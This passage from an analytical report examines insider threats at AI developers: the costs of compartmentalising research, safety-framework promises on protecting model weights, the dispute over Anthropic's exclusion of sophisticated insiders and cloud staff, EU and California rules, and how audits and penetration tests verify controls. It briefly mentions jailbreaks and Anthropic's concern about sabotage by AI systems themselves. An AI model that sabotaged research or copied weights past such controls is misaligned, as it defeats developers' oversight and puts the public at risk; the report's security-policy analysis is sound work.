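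Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos, but this is weak evidence for Groves's policy of strict compartments, because the Soviet Union would have wanted spies in the laboratory that designed the bomb however it was run. Strict compartments did not keep spies out of Oak Ridge. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, checked radiation levels there, which took him into many parts of the site. Some jobs at AI developers give similarly broad access, such as maintaining computers for every team.

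### Lost productivity, trust and research quality

Critics of compartments argue that AI research depends on combining ideas from different teams. A team that can't see another's results might repeat the 37 failed experiments in the earlier example. Fewer colleagues can find mistakes in a secret method, so the research may get worse as well as slower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who favour compartments, acknowledge that ISL5's ban on working in more than one is especially hard on AI researchers.

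The critics' evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. City AM reported that tenting frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security in its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". But those measures were meant to contain AI agents and included pausing some training, so they don't show how burdensome it is to restrict employees.

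Supporters can point out that OpenAI developed o1, one of its most important models, under tenting, so strict compartments evidently do not prevent good research, though nobody knows whether o1 would have arrived sooner without them. Supporters also argue that companies are biased towards speed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives that year about poor security in model testing and were told that tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time.

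American intelligence agencies have at different times shared information too narrowly and too widely. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised agencies for not sharing what they knew about the hijackers, and urged them to replace "need to know" with a culture of sharing. Agencies then shared more widely. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that a very large number of people could use. She didn't need most of them for her job, so narrower access would have limited the loss.

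The evidence on monitoring and trust is mixed too. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined studies of more than 23,000 workers whose employers monitored their performance electronically. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and found that detectable theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by 7%. Neither study involved spies or AI researchers, who can change jobs more easily than most workers.

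A developer can reduce the damage that monitoring does to trust by telling employees what it monitors and why, and by limiting who may read the results. This matters most at ISL4, where investigators may read the content of messages. Those investigators could see who had written to a regulator or an outside safety group, and an employee who expected that might not write at all.

Reasonable people disagree about whether dividing information is worth the lost research time. Suppose, as a rough example, that a developer with 1,000 employees is six months ahead of its closest rival, and that one compromised person who could see everything would destroy that lead. Dividing the company into 20 compartments would slow its research by 10%, losing about 37 days of progress over a year. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the developer would lose an average of 115 days of its lead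 with open access and nine with compartments. Compartments are clearly worth having in this example, because the total loss would be 46 days even after including the slower research.

If the chance is only 0.01%, open access shortens the developer's lead by an average of 17 days, and compartments delay the developer by more time than they save. The two options break even when about one employee in 4,000 is compromised each year. The calculation counts only the developer's lead over its rival, so anyone who also fears what a hostile state would do with the method should accept a greater slowdown.

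Developers cannot easily measure how many of their staff are compromised, but they could measure how much dividing information slows research. They could record how long researchers wait for answers from other compartments, how often they are refused, and how many experiments repeat another team's work. No developer has published such figures.

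## What developers promise and what governments require

Developers publish little about their internal controls, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by their promises. A security promise is useful only if it specifies an asset, an adversary and the evidence that the protection works. Unlike "We take security seriously", the promise "No single employee can copy our model weights, and an outside firm tests this every year" specifies all three, and a test could prove it false.

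### Which insiders each framework covers

Leading developers describe how they will manage severe risks in documents usually called safety frameworks. The security promises in them mostly concern model weights.

| Developer | Framework | Insiders covered | Insiders left out or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | People who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | People who have or can request that access; insiders working for a state |
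| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Staff in general, through limits on access | No list of who is in or out of scope |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Depends on the model's abilities | Most insiders, for models that need only RAND's level 2 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025; since replaced) | None by name, though only a small group may use the most dangerous models | No list |
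| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Any "motivated non-state actor", which would include a lone insider | Insiders working for a state |

Companies revise these documents often, so each row applies only to the version shown. Anthropic issued five versions in the first seven months of 2026.

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 is not aimed at insiders. xAI's wording covers an engineer who steals weights to start a business, but not one with the same access who steals them for a foreign intelligence service.

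OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised by type of protection rather than type of adversary. In May 2026, the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

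None of the five frameworks contains a comparably specific promise about algorithmic insights. Anthropic came close in February 2026, when it listed possible long-term security projects. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), these included continuous vetting for high-risk jobs and extra protection for its most valuable algorithms. The company instead chose a trial of research under extreme security and a way to verify which weights had produced a model's output.

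### The standard Anthropic changed in 2025

Anthropic's exclusions are the easiest to examine because the company wrote them down. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

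Under that version, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and employees. But the policy covered only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded anyone compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time.

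"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access rather than their skill, so an engineer who can request an hour on a machine that runs the model counts as sophisticated even if she knows nothing about hacking. The policy therefore excluded the people who could most easily copy the weights, whereas the previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

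Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the company's reasons in a record of past changes. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they had little effect on the risk. For models that can do AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

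Comparing weight theft with jailbreaks is reasonable, but a single theft can also give many people access to the model if the thief posts the weights online. The developer cannot recall published weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. The small number of employees is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to steal.

Excluding these insiders also weakens the promise about outsiders, since a gang that hijacks the engineer's account has her access.

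The timing suggests that Anthropic might have struggled to meet the older wording before the launch. No public evidence shows whether it did.

### The dispute over cloud staff

In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, which includes any at Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
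2. Those companies run Claude in many of their ordinary data centres, so the weights are there.
3. If a senior executive approved, an espionage team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments without exception. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later message that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

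Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies, and cited CISA's definition, which is based on access. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader meaning would raise the number of excluded insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

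That reply exposed a problem in the policy's wording, which referred to access to *systems that process* the weights. A data centre technician may have access to those systems without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy was worded as it was. He also said he considered cloud staff with only physical access to be in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

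Anthropic's position is weak on either reading. If cloud staff are among the insiders Anthropic excludes, it made no promise about some of the people who handle its machines. If its promise does cover them, outsiders cannot check it, and Habryka's fourth premise matters most. The physical attacks that university researchers published in 2025 make that premise more plausible, but they do not show that anyone could extract Claude's weights from a particular provider's machines.

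A commenter defended the providers by pointing to Amazon's Nitro system. Habryka replied that hardware has a long record of failing against people who can open it, and that Anthropic's paper on confidential computing implied that data centres were not yet ready.

To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know which machines hold readable weights, who can touch or log in to them, whether Anthropic can see the entry records, and whether a provider's executive could alter those records. Habryka inferred where the weights were from the regions where the providers sell Claude. Those regions show roughly where the model runs, but not how well the provider protects it.

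The disagreement about the policy is separate from how likely such a theft is. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and said he mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He was also unsure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since companies that expect rivals to steal their models may race less hard to build them. But weak security is a dangerous way to slow a race, because a thief may also remove a model's safeguards.

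### What replaced the 2025 standard

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new text does not define "insider". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

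Anthropic's strictest language about insiders is in its recommendations. These say that once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Controls would apply to staff "up to and including the company's CEO", and security against theft would be roughly at RAND's level 4. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed this as a requirement to protect against insiders, but Anthropic writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

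Anthropic does make some conditional commitments. If it has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. If all its close competitors can make that case, it will match their protections or delay. To judge whether either condition holds, Anthropic needs to know how far its rivals have got and how well they protect their models, and rivals try to keep both secret.

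For now, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them or the most advanced state attackers.

Anthropic (2026) also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, including better physical security at data centres. But it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the improvements could arrive months after the models that most need them, even if Anthropic meets the July deadline.

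### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign it must define which adversaries their security should stop, including "insider threats". They are expected to run background checks on employees and contractors who have or could reasonably get access to unpublished weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

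Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code does not specify how capable an insider a company must be able to stop, so an exclusion like Anthropic's may comply with it.

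California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum standard for this protection, but a developer that breaks its published promises violates the law. The state's Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, about what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for 14 minutes of computing.

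Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stopping every malicious employee risks a fine if one succeeds, so it is safer to describe its "access controls" in general terms. Companies can also leave their strongest commitments out of the documents the law requires. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

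The two laws also differ on what a company must report after a theft. If a contractor copies a model's weights, SB 53 makes the theft a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that has signed the European code should tell the Commission's AI Office within five days of discovering the theft, even if nobody has been hurt. The public might not be told in either case.

American federal law applies to AI developers mainly when they supply the military. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The framework must address insider threats as well as theft, tampering and supply-chain weaknesses. The department would enforce it through its contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the military would have no duty under it. The presidential memorandum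 on vetting imposes none either.

### How the promises compare with the evidence

No confirmed theft of model weights contradicts developers' promises, but thefts can go undetected. The disclosed incidents are more informative, and most involve things that developers do not promise to protect in their frameworks.

The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 never obtained its weights, so the incident did not show that Anthropic had broken its promise about theft. But it revealed how little protection there was against a temporary worker gaining access to an unreleased model. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic concluded there was an increased chance of similar problems it did not yet know about.

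Its monitoring also has gaps. According to ai.rud.is, in August automated checks of how employees use AI still did not cover every employee or all activity on the most sensitive computers. That is well short of the goal for January.

The frameworks' main promises also don't cover the alleged bugging at OpenAI, because an employee could record a company's meetings even if its model weights were perfectly protected.

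Audits offer limited reassurance. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold common security certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor checks whether a company follows a set of controls. A certificate can show that the company closes the accounts of people who leave, but not that its controls would stop a determined engineer. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

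In most of the publicly known tests by outsiders, such as Cathedral's, the testers started from outside the company. Nobody has published the results of a test in which a trusted person with an ordinary engineer's access tries to take a dummy weights file out of the company.

Such a test could produce a figure without revealing how the controls work. If testers tried 30 routes chosen at random and all failed, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such routes work (0.9 to the power of 30 is about 0.04). But a real thief would not choose at random and needs only one route that works, so the test can more easily show that a company's promise is false than confirm that it is true.

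### Secrecy and independent verification

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. If a company announced that its software raises an alarm when someone copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day, a thief would know to copy less. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help a thief even more. Anthropic's August report names ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether two-person approval has an exception.

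Keeping security controls secret is less useful against insiders than against outsiders. An engineer who works with the weights learns many of the controls on the job, and could describe them to a foreign intelligence service if recruited by one. Hiding a control from the public may therefore keep customers and regulators from learning about it without hiding it from the people it is meant to stop. Secrecy makes more sense for alarm thresholds, canary traps and other measures that most employees don't know about.

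The case for independent verification is that companies otherwise judge their own work and have commercial reasons to judge it favorably. They also miss problems, as Anthropic did with the Mythos incident, which it learned about from an outsider. Publishing the verifiers' findings would help customers and governments choose between developers, which would reward companies that spend money on security.

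Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial stake in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted risk report and have 30 days to comment on it publicly without revealing its secrets. Anthropic is required to use them only if its models have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information important to judging the risk. The company's board of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also ask for a review at any time. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company said in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, a public report that omits such information would now need an outside review.

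Reviewers must have expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is different from expertise in catching spies. A reviewer who can judge whether a model helps with weapons may not be able to judge whether a cloud technician could copy it. Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, so it could send the security appendix to a specialist firm.

Employees can provide another check. Anthropic shares the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but the company decided that some of the contents needed tighter access limits. At the 0.1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, there would still be an 18% chance each year that at least one of 200 readers is compromised. Five outside reviewers with the same individual risk would add little,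 so the danger of leaks is a poor reason to refuse them access if 200 employees already have it.
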